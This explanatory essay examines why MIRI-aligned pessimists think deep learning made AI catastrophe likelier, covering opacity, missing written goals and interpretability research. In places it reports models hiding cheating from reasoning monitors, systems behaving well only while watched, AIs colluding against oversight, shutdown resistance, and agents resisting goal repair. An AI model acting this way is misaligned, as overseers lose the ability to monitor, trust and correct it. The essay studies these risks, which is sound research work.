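# Why some alignment pessimists say deep learning made catastrophe more likely

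## The claim and the older picture of AI it is measured against

In deep learning, developers build artificial intelligence (AI) by adjusting the numbers inside a large artificial neural network until its outputs score well on examples or tasks. Deep learning has displaced most rival approaches since about 2012, and the chatbots and coding agents of the 2020s are built with it. A small group of researchers and writers who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe think the rise of deep learning made it more likely. By catastrophe they mean human extinction or the permanent loss of human control.

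These pessimists give four reasons. Nobody can read a trained network's numbers and work out in full what it will do. The network holds no written statement of its goal that anyone could check. Strong abilities came from fairly simple methods and more computing power, without the deep theory of intelligence that many people had expected to need first. Powerful systems are also coming sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. Each reason depends on a comparison between deep learning and either another kind of AI or a slower course of events, so the reasons are hard to judge without knowing what the pessimists had in mind before.

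### The pessimists and their estimates

Most of the pessimists who make this claim work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Nate Soares, its president, joined in 2014 after working as a software engineer at Google and wrote many of its technical research agendas, according to Razib Khan's podcast episode *Nate Soares*. Rob Bensinger, a colleague, has done much of the work of explaining their views to outsiders.

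In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky expects present techniques to lead to everyone's death "with probability roughly 1". *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), citing The Times, reports that Soares puts the chance of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue. The article also lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three AI companies as sharing his view, but they signed a joint statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which someone who puts the risk at 5% could also sign. By comparison, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher".

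A very high probability of catastrophe still leaves some hope. Bensinger, who basically agreed with Yudkowsky's picture, wrote *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021) to correct readers who had taken "very dire" to mean "give up".

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. Yudkowsky treats generality as a matter of degree. In *Full Transcript*, the written version of a podcast interview recorded soon after ChatGPT came out, he points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can look at a beehive and imagine a honeycomb-shaped dam. Even humans are not fully general, since they are much better at throwing things than at programming.

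Superintelligence is a further step, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Yudkowsky explains it by comparison with chess engines. No human can find a better move than the one a strong engine chooses, though that move may not be perfect. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over all of humanity in every domain. He estimated the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero.

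Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. In an essay on the MIRI site, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts any outcome with survivors as success. This is a much lower standard than flawless ethics, which the word "alignment" can suggest and which pessimists are often accused of demanding.

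The core argument for expecting failure applies to a superintelligence of any design, not just one built from neural networks. A mind can in principle combine great intelligence with almost any goal, so making a machine smart does not ensure that it will be kind. Almost any goal also gives a capable machine reasons to gather resources, improve itself and keep its makers from interfering. And nobody knows how to reliably give such a machine the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky adds that people must succeed on their first try with a dangerous system, since failure would leave nobody to learn from it. The pessimists were therefore already alarmed before deep learning gave them further cause.

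### The designed mind of the 2000s

The writers who worried about AI in the 2000s mostly pictured a program that somebody had designed. In its idealised form the program has three parts. One holds its beliefs, as probabilities. Another holds its goal, in the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number so that the program can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. A planner then combines the two. For each available plan *a* it computes the expected utility,

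EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

that is, the probability of each outcome *o* under the plan, times the utility of that outcome, added up over all outcomes. It carries out the plan with the highest total.

Suppose a program runs a factory and its utility function counts only paperclips. A cautious plan yields 100 paperclips with probability 0.9 and otherwise none, for an expected utility of 90. A reckless plan yields 1,000 with probability 0.2 and otherwise none, for an expected utility of 200. The program picks the reckless plan. It would do so even if that plan poisoned the local river, because the function has no term for the river's condition.

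In this older picture, a designer who wrote down the wrong function would get a machine that pursued the wrong goal very competently, and writing down everything people care about looked extremely hard. But the designer could at least find the function in the program, read it, and try to prove something about what the planner would do with it.

Actual proposals were messier than the three-part ideal. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided intelligence into many specialised, interdependent processes on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. None of these levels is a separate goal component, but the proposal shares with the idealised agent the assumption that an engineer would know what each level is for and why it works.

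The older picture is of an AI that its makers understand, whatever its parts consist of. This is different from symbolic AI, the research tradition that tried to build intelligence from explicit logical rules. Yudkowsky had a low opinion of that tradition too. In November 2008 he published *Logical or Connectionist AI?* ("connectionist" is an older word for systems built from neural networks). MinibearRex (2012), introducing a rerun of the post, summarised its point as being that logic and neural networks are just two of many possible designs. In 2025 a critic wrote that Yudkowsky had still backed symbolic AI around 2015, but the critic later called his own recollection unreliable.

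### How developers train a network

Deep learning works quite differently. For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. Engineers choose the layout of the network and fill it with random numbers. These adjustable numbers are the weights, and together they determine what the network does. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a short essay on whether such networks are really unreadable, mentions blocks of 4096 by 512 by 1024, which is a little over two billion numbers in one block.
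2. Software feeds in a stretch of text with the next word hidden. The network multiplies and adds its way through the weights and produces a probability for each possible next word.
3. A formula, the loss function, turns the error into a single number. The number is small if the network gave the true word a high probability.
4. For each weight, calculus supplies the direction in which a slight change would reduce the error. The software moves every weight a small step that way: new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the error with respect to that weight). Engineers call this gradient descent.
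5. The software repeats the last three steps over an enormous quantity of text.

Developers then usually train the network further, on answers that people have rated or on tasks that a program can mark.

Developers choose a deep learning system's architecture, loss function and training data, but training produces its knowledge, its planning habits and whatever comes to serve as its goal. The pessimists strongly object to equating that goal with the loss function. Scott Alexander, explaining their position on his blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that a developer may be teaching a system to win at chess and still have no idea what it is learning. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having many children but produced humans who wanted sex. The difference hardly showed until people invented contraception.

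Yudkowsky and Soares summarize the contrast in the slogan "grown, not crafted", the title of the second chapter of their 2025 book. The chapter's online supplement, *Grown, Not Crafted*, explains that AIs run as code on computers but break many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. A gardener can choose the seed, soil and light, and can throw out plants that grow badly, but cannot draw up a plan of the leaf. The slogan is a fair description of the training procedure, but most of the dispute is about whether things grown this way are more dangerous than things built by hand.

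### From the 2008 debate to the 2025 book

The shift from the older picture to the present one took less than twenty years.

- In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about how suddenly AI might transform the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected the exchange as a book.
- In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to deep learning.
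- In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
- In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model that could attempt many tasks nobody had specifically programmed. Yudkowsky regards GPT-3 as the big leap forward and ChatGPT, which reached the public in 2022, as its commercial version.
- In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long conversations in which Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment with other researchers, among them Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI.
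- In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares used the book's publicity to argue for an international ban on research toward superintelligence, as in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

### More likely than what?

"Deep learning made catastrophe more likely" is an incomplete sentence, and people on both sides complete it in different ways.

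The claim can mean that the speaker now gives catastrophe a higher probability than before. This change, called an update, need not involve any opinion about neural networks as such. Suppose someone has always thought that AGI arriving within thirty years would have a 0.9 probability of ending in catastrophe. Progress in deep learning then persuades them to raise their probability of AGI within thirty years from 0.3 to 0.8. Their probability of catastrophe from AGI in that period rises from 0.27 to 0.72, although their view of how dangerous AGI would be has not changed.

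The claim can also mean that catastrophe is more likely with deep learning than it would have been if some other kind of AI had come first. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee writing in his own name in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, makes this comparison. As he understands Yudkowsky, alignment would be hard even for a machine made of "nuts and bolts that you thoroughly understand", and deep learning "makes it worse" because its products are grown. The comparison could in principle favor deep learning. In a review of the book that a critic quoted in the same discussion, Clara Collier pointed out that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. Sabien calls that badly wrong and refers readers to the book's online supplement.

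A more basic objection to the comparison is that the safer, readable kind of AI may never have been possible. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that general intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple connected units. Its evidence is that animals became clever by packing in more neurons, and that simple networks took only a few years to beat specialised programs that engineers had spent hundreds of thousands of hours building. The essay admits that this is not proof. If it is right, there is little point in regretting that AI developers did not build readable systems. Its conclusion could still be very bad news, as the essay acknowledges. Someone who had been counting on a readable design would have good reason to be more alarmed on learning that none was possible.

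The last reading of the claim is that catastrophe is more likely than it would be if AGI were further off. Yudkowsky relies heavily on this comparison in his essay for MIRI. He thinks people could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have a deadline and only one critical try, and he regards either one alone as a terrible challenge. In this argument, deep learning matters only because it brought the deadline closer, so any other method that worked as early would do the same harm.

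Of the four reasons, unreadable weights and missing goals are complaints about the design, and shorter timelines are a complaint about time. The success of simple methods is mainly a reason for people to revise their earlier beliefs, though it also bears on how much time is left.

Participants in the debate often switch between meanings of the claim within a few paragraphs. Collier complains that the technology has changed completely since 2008 while "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed", which is a charge about MIRI's own history. Sabien replies that the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI was never crucial to MIRI's view, that deep learning nevertheless makes matters worse, and that events since 2015 have on the whole strengthened the case for concern. His second point compares designs, and his third is about changing one's mind. All three can be true, but only if the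 choice of design adds fairly little to an already very high level of alarm, since someone who starts with a 95% estimate of catastrophe can raise it by at most five points.

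## Trained weights that nobody can read

A loan rule shows on a small scale what the pessimists mean by their first reason. Suppose a bank wants software to decide on applications, and a programmer writes this:

approve if (yearly income ≥ 3 × yearly repayments) and (credit history ≥ 3 years); otherwise refuse.

A reviewer who has never met the programmer can read the rule in a few seconds. If the programmer had slipped in another condition that refused everyone from one part of town, the reviewer would spot it before the bank started using the software.

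Suppose the bank instead trains a small neural network on its past decisions. The application form has 40 fields, and the network passes them through two layers of 64 units each to a single output. That takes 40 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 6,720 weights. After training, the network agrees with the written rule on every past application. The reviewer opens the file and can see all 6,720 numbers, such as −0.218, but none of them stands for income or credit history, and the reviewer still does not know what rule the network follows.

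The bank's records may not settle the matter either. Suppose the applicants in them with short credit histories are exactly the ones under 21. A network that rejects people with short histories and a network that rejects young people then give the same answer on every record. Their answers differ only when someone like a forty-year-old who has just moved to the country applies. With a network this small, the reviewer can invent applicants, change the age while keeping the credit history fixed, and watch the output. This works because the form has only 40 fields and the network cannot detect that it is being tested.

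### From unreadable weights to a higher risk

For AGI, the pessimists' inference runs as follows.

1. If engineers could read a system's design, they could look for a dangerous plan before switching it on.
2. Nobody can read a large trained network that way, so engineers have to judge it by its behaviour.
3. Many different inner goals would produce the same good behaviour in tests. One is the goal the makers wanted. Others are goals that a clever system could best serve by behaving well for as long as people are watching.
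4. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence about what the system will do once it no longer needs anyone's approval.

Suppose engineers think a new system is equally likely to be safe or deceptive. Suppose also that a safe system always passes their tests and a deceptive one passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system is safe is 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 0.51, so the engineers have learned almost nothing. If they could inspect the system's internals with a method that clears 90% of safe systems and only 10% of deceptive ones, a clear result would raise the probability to about 0.9. But ordinary tests are this uninformative only if deceptive systems are good at passing them. If a deceptive system passed only 30% of the time, a pass would raise the probability of safety to about 0.77 without any inspection.

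Opacity removes a safeguard but does not itself make a system dangerous. It raises the probability of catastrophe only if people could otherwise have inspected the system and would have acted on what they found.

Yudkowsky doubts that people would have responded well enough to warnings found by reading a system's weights. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his essay for MIRI, he supposes that researchers discover that a medium-strength system is planning to kill everyone. He argues that a careful company would then decline to run it, but a less careful one would destroy the world two years later. Nor would the discovery teach anyone how to build a stronger system that wasn't planning the same thing. If such warnings would rarely have saved anybody, opacity is a major cause for alarm only if a readable design offers more than a warning. Engineers who understand why a system works might be able to change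 its goals, and the pessimists are probably more concerned about losing that ability.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* is an edited chat from September 2021 in which Yudkowsky took questions from mostly anonymous invitees. One invitee thought he underrated the value of solving small problems. Yudkowsky replied that humanity would have a heap of papers about small problems but would still face a "completely inscrutable model" that would kill everyone if made more powerful. He respected the work of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, the study of what a trained network is computing. But he predicted that Olah would "get far too little done far too late". He said researchers would have an interesting picture of the attention patterns in layer 47 when they needed to know whether the system was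 plotting to kill them.

The invitee answered that no amount of computing power would make GPT kill everyone, and that people could see this without knowing what went on inside it. This is a fair point about weak systems. If a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, people don't need to read its weights to know it's safe, so opacity starts to matter only as capability grows.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in the same chat, hoped to constrain AI with mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky conceded in reply that even if some very different method produced an AI with a goal built from parts that programmers understood, they would still need "much shakier reasoning" to claim that this goal meant what people wanted it to mean. He thinks a readable AI would be less bad, but he does not claim that it would be safe.

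The MIRI essay of the following year split the complaint about opacity into several parts. Engineers currently have no general way to give a system a particular inner property or to check that it has one, and can only score its outward behaviour. A system that understands its situation can choose what its testers see, including how clever it appears. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect.

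The essay also holds that whatever lies behind the numbers is probably too alien to translate into human concepts, even if people could see it. Better tools could in principle make the numbers readable, but if the concepts behind them have no human equivalent, people would not understand even a perfect tool's output.

Soares made a broader complaint in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Early AI researchers tried to develop a theory of thinking and failed, and most of their successors gave up on this because building larger networks worked better. As a result, he wrote, people have little idea what passes for motivation inside a language model, or what training does to the internals. He also proposed a demanding test of understanding. Researchers who understood a network could write small programs by hand to do parts of its work that nobody previously knew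 how to program, and they could predict its odd failures. He thought the field mostly lacked such understanding.

He expects anyone who gets a clear view inside to find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Untangling the mess would make the system easier to aim but also more capable, and he guesses that the big capability gains would come first. If he is right, today's opacity holds capabilities back somewhat, which counts a little against the claim that opacity makes catastrophe more likely.

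Some readers rejected the history. One commenter under the post found it odd to say that AI became less scientific just when researchers finally had working machine intelligence to study. The commenter compared them to the Wright brothers, who threw out much of the accepted aerodynamics and built their own database by experiment. Another, defending Soares's post, thought modern machine learning was closer to ancient cookery and medicine than to modern chemistry, with a few recent rules of thumb and little power to explain or predict what a given system does. The second comparison seems more accurate for 2023. Still, ancient cooks fed people quite well without any chemistry, partly because a bad dish rarely caused widespread deaths. The pessimists think ignorance is less tolerable in AI because people could not survive even one mistake.

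### What interpretability recovers, and what it misses

The builders of these systems largely agree with the pessimists on the basic facts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another or why it sometimes makes a mistake. The Algorithmic Bridge, a blog about AI, quotes him as guessing that people understand perhaps 3% of how neural networks work. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say the field understands AIs less than one-thousandth as well as an engineer understands the gears in a machine, though they add that they did not calculate the figure. Neither number is a measurement, because there is no unit for understanding, and the results of particular interpretability methods are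 more informative.

One such method is the sparse autoencoder. A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers cannot label the units one by one. They train a second network to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. If *x* is the list of numbers describing the activity at one moment, the second network looks for

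*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a dictionary entry, or feature, and training pushes nearly all of the strengths *f* to zero. Researchers then look at which texts switch a feature on, and give it a name.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge almost constantly. But the features left up to 35% of the variation in the layer's activity unexplained. And although the model could list all the boroughs of London, the team found features for only about 60% of them.

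Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). When they replaced the model's original activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the activity the dictionary missed contributed a good deal to the model's performance.

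Circuit tracing goes further by following how features cause one another. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute and graphed the influences between features. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated features for candidate rhyme words before it began the second line. This is evidence of planning inside a network, which tests of behaviour could only hint at. But the team got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a fraction of the mechanism.

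All of these models are well behind those on sale in autumn 2026, and the percentages may not carry over to newer ones.

Simpler tools have sometimes done better. A linear probe multiplies each number in the network's activity by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results, and triggers an alert if the total is high. Probes have identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when a trick of wording kept the model from refusing. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that probes detected harmful prompts better than more sophisticated methods did, and took little enough computation to run on every request. But researchers need labelled examples to set the coefficients. Although they can collect thousands of harmful requests, they have no verified examples of a superhuman system plotting against its makers, so a probe for that would have to rely on imitations.

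Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can read it. Reading it has already settled some questions that the models' behaviour left open. For instance, after Palisade Research showed models resisting shutdown, researchers who read the models' reasoning attributed the resistance to confusion, not a drive to survive.

Written reasoning can be incomplete, however. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and openly wrote that it was going to. When they penalised it for writing such thoughts, it learned to leave them out and went on cheating. On a small scale, this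 closely matches what Yudkowsky had predicted about training against a detector. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become less reliable to monitor.

The claim that engineers have only behaviour to go on is therefore no longer literally true. They also have partial readings of the model's internals, which are much better at raising suspicion than at removing it. A team that sees a feature for deception switch on at the wrong moment has learned something important. But while a third of the activity remains unexplained, the team learns rather little from finding no such feature, and a safety check needs that kind of negative result to be reliable.

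### Would any system this capable be unreadable?

Perhaps any general intelligence would be hard to read, however it was built. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that big blocks of numbers multiplied in step are by far the easiest to study of the known ways to build one. Brain cells fire at irregular times, which makes their signals harder to untangle, and in an artificial brain built from physical components, measuring the strength of even one connection might take enormous effort. The essay attributes the remaining difficulty to subject matter. A model trained on all human writing has to represent everything people write about, so any other model that predicted text equally well would be about as hard to read at first.

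A 2006 proof by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gives this some mathematical support. It shows that a computable method able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be roughly that complex, so no short program can predict everything. But the theorem concerns only the program's length, and a very long program may still be orderly.

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth disputes that the alternatives to deep learning are easier to read. His example is a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram is readable because a person chose its few variables and named them. A diagram learned from raw data might instead show that node 48,201 influences node 6,773 with strength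 0.034. Commenters on Wentworth's post mostly accepted the point for models that learn from data, calling the difference one of degree, though one thought the title too strong.

People can make a network easier to interpret by making it sparse, but according to a comment on the forum post *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, making it sparse enough to help makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues more generally that the countless weak connections that make complex systems powerful also make them opaque.

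The pessimists reasonably answer that they never needed to read everything. An AI's knowledge that tyres are usually black can stay tangled, because they wanted to understand only the much smaller machinery that uses such knowledge to choose actions. Similarly, in computer security, a programmer can easily write a program that is certain to stop, by allowing only loops with a fixed number of turns, but may be unable to find out whether a stranger's arbitrary program ever stops. People generally get trustworthy software by restricting how they build it, and gradient descent imposes hardly any such restriction.

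But nobody knows whether anyone could have built a general intelligence under such restrictions. The best examples are narrow systems such as the chess engine Stockfish, which played far above human level before it adopted any neural network in 2020, with code that people could read and improve line by line. In a discussion under the essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a critic suggested that networks of connected units are better only for "blind development", where nobody knows beforehand what kind of method will work. The essayist replied that coping with an unfamiliar domain is more or less what intelligence is.

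On current evidence, this objection seriously weakens the claim that deep learning was a worse route than another available one, but it does not make an unreadable superintelligence any less dangerous.

### Full access to the numbers

Developers can record every signal in a network, restore it to an earlier state and try a different question, as often as they like and without the network remembering. A neurosurgeon cannot do this with a patient's brain. Developers can also change the network's internals directly. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* mentions researchers who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and others who steered a maze-solving network towards different targets by altering a single internal value. The maze researchers had found the network's attraction to cheese with the first and simplest method they tried, and they wondered whether something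 as simple might one day remove deception.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses a comparison with biology to argue that perfect access to a network's weights has not yet produced good understanding. Biologists cannot read off the position of every atom in an organ, yet they understand organs far better than AI researchers understand networks. Neuroscientists also know more about AI researchers' brains than the researchers know about their AIs. This is a fair description of the present, but biology had a long head start, and the comparison does not show that access is worthless.

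Soares raises a harder problem for reruns. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he compares testing an AI to making a man called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he can be trusted with a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up. Commanding a real army is a different situation and may bring out different thoughts. Developers can feed a network false evidence that it has escaped control, and repeat this a million times with variations. But to know that the false evidence puts the network in the same state as a real escape would, they need a theory of how it thinks, which they lack.

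Even so, the advantage is large. A trained network is harder to study than the loan rule, but far easier to study than a brain or a machine built closely on one. Researchers can also rerun it with variations, which makes deception harder to sustain because a deceiver has to get through every one. If AGI was always going to be brain-like, this feature of deep learning is good news, and the pessimists give that point less credit than it deserves.

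### Simple functions and strange insides

Experiments suggest that neural networks favour simple functions even before training. This weakens one reason for alarm, the idea that a trained network is a random pick from all the programs that would have passed the same tests. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) repeatedly filled a small network with random weights. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 combinations, so there were 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions from inputs to a yes-or-no answer. If random weights favoured none of these functions, the same one would practically never have appeared twice, but simple functions kept appearing. A network that behaves well on a great many examples is therefore probably following a fairly simple rule, and an elaborate hidden scheme that happens to fit is less likely than a bare count of possibilities would suggest.

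A bias toward simplicity helps against some fears and hardly at all against others. "Refuse short credit histories" and "refuse applicants under 21" are about equally simple, so the bias would not favour either rule. The goals that worry pessimists may be simple too. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that general competence has a fairly simple core, which training tends to find, and that wanting what humans want has no equally simple core. If he is right, a bias toward simplicity would favour a capable planner but not necessarily a kind one. He supports this chiefly with the case of human evolution. He does not measure how simple either core is for a network, and the dispute largely depends on that.

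A network can also compute a simple function in an unexpected way. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. It turned each number into angles and combined them using trigonometric identities. Nobody had taught it this method, and few people would have guessed it in advance. Yet the method was orderly, and the researchers were able to read it. A single case with a tiny network is limited evidence, but it fits the optimists' hope of finding structure inside networks at least as well as it fits Soares's expectation of a mess.

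### Could opacity protect people?

George Hotz, the programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, thinks opacity is good. Suppose two powerful AIs would both gain by joining forces against humanity, but either would lose badly if it acted alone. If they could read each other's code, each could verify that the other would cooperate. Hotz argues that opaque AIs cannot prove their intentions to each other, so they cannot safely collude.

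He is attacking a premise the pessimists do hold. The MIRI essay warns against relying on one AI to watch another, because advanced AIs could come to trust each other by reasoning about each other's code. Humans cannot reason reliably about such code, so they would be excluded from the agreement. But the essay allows for AIs that have only probabilities about each other's code, and a good enough probability may suffice without a proof. Humans conspire without being able to read each other's brains. A copy of a network can also learn a good deal about another copy by considering what it would do itself.

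Opacity also depends on the reader. Weights that baffle people might be legible to an AI that is much better at interpreting them. Hotz's protection would then last only while AIs are about as bad at reading one another as humans are at reading them, and during that time the people relying on it would have no proof of any AI's intentions either. It does nothing against a single system that needs no partners.

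## No written goal to inspect or prove things about

The pessimists' second reason for alarm is that deep learning produces no written goal. If an AI had one, people could tolerate a great deal of opacity in the rest of it. Even if the program held billions of tangled facts, its makers could open a short file and see what it was using them for.

### A goal kept in one place

In the older design, the utility function is a separate part of the program. The paperclip factory in the earlier example preferred the reckless plan, worth 200, to the cautious one, worth 90, because its function counted only paperclips and not the state of the river. An engineer who spotted the omission could mend it in one line:

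U = paperclips − 500 × (1 if the river is poisoned, 0 if not).

If the reckless plan is certain to poison the river, its expected utility drops from 200 to −300, and the program switches to the cautious plan. The engineer has not changed the program's beliefs or its planner.

Keeping the goal separate also lets people reason about self-modification. If the repaired program could replace itself with a faster version that lacks the river term, it would rate the replacement using its current function. The faster version would choose the reckless plan, which that function scores at −300, so the program would reject the replacement. The same argument applies to any agent that judges its own rewrites by its current utility function. Unfortunately, this includes an agent with the wrong function, which would have a reason to resist repair.

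### What MIRI hoped to prove

The factory program can reject the faster version only because it knows which plan that version would choose. It could not know this about a successor much smarter than itself. MIRI calls reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The short reference page *Vingean reflection* uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through positions, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

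MIRI wanted an AI to have equally good grounds for trusting each new version of itself, and Yudkowsky thought statistical testing could not provide them. He explained why in a draft paper he posted in 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. If every rewrite carries an independent risk of ruining the AI's goal, the total risk grows with each one. At a 1% risk per rewrite, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. A mathematical proof adds no new risk at each step, as long as its axioms are true.

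Logic limits how far a formal system can prove its own reliability. An AI might try to reason that its successor will be safe because it will act only after proving an action safe. If the successor uses the same formal system, this reasoning assumes that everything the system proves is true. Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove □P → P, where □P means "the system proves P", then it can already prove P. A system that could prove □P → P for every statement P would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff found partial solutions for agents that reason by strict logic, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any realistic agent must.

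In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein made this part of a wider programme. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers correct it. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, and the one on Vingean reflection followed in January 2015.

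The programme was less ambitious than its reputation suggests. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to state exactly what problem a superintelligence should solve, as Claude Shannon did for chess when he described perfect play as a search through a tree of moves, long before anyone could build a strong chess program. They did not expect to prove soon that a finished superintelligence would be good. In a revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), they described the most tractable part as finding an architecture that people could align with at least some end goal.

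One of their toy problems shows how researchers could have worked with a readable utility function. Suppose the factory program expects a utility of 90 from running normally and 0 if somebody presses its off switch. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. Stuart Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, adds 90 to the value of being switched off, so the program gains nothing by interfering. But it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working, and Soares and Fallenstein considered the technique only a partial solution.

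Commenters under the 2013 post doubted that any of this would apply to real AI. One suggested that the formal model might be one of 10¹⁰ equally likely designs, and thought it better to wait until people could see what AGI would look like. Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was very far from a realistic AI, but replied that a researcher who cannot solve the idealised problem is even further from solving the real one. The critic was right to doubt that the model would match real AI systems. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would spend about half of its research time on a new agenda on machine-learning systems.

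### What training leaves behind

A trained network has no part that corresponds to U. The loss function that guides training has the form

L(*w*) = average over the training examples of error(output of the network with weights *w*, desired output).

When training ends, developers keep the weights and no longer need the loss function L. Nothing in the saved file is labelled "goal", and any goal the system has learned is spread through the weights along with everything else it has learned.

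L also has no term for the reason behind an output, so networks that agree on every training example get the same score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this point. Training is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. The paper proves that ambiguous training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, but the proof does not establish how often this happens.

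### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The training levels varied greatly, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network learned to reach it reliably. When the team then put the coin in random places, the character still dodged enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

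Raw success rates can hide this. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The network had two components, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic's estimates depended on location. Someone who looked for the agent's goal in the critic, the component that most resembles a utility function, would therefore have been misled about what the agent was about to do.

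The problem was easy to fix in this game. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, though nobody had decided that colour should count for more than shape.

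Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem and, to some extent, predict it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training that concentrates on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These tend to be levels where the intended goal and its substitute require different actions, so the agent gets more practice at telling the two goals apart.

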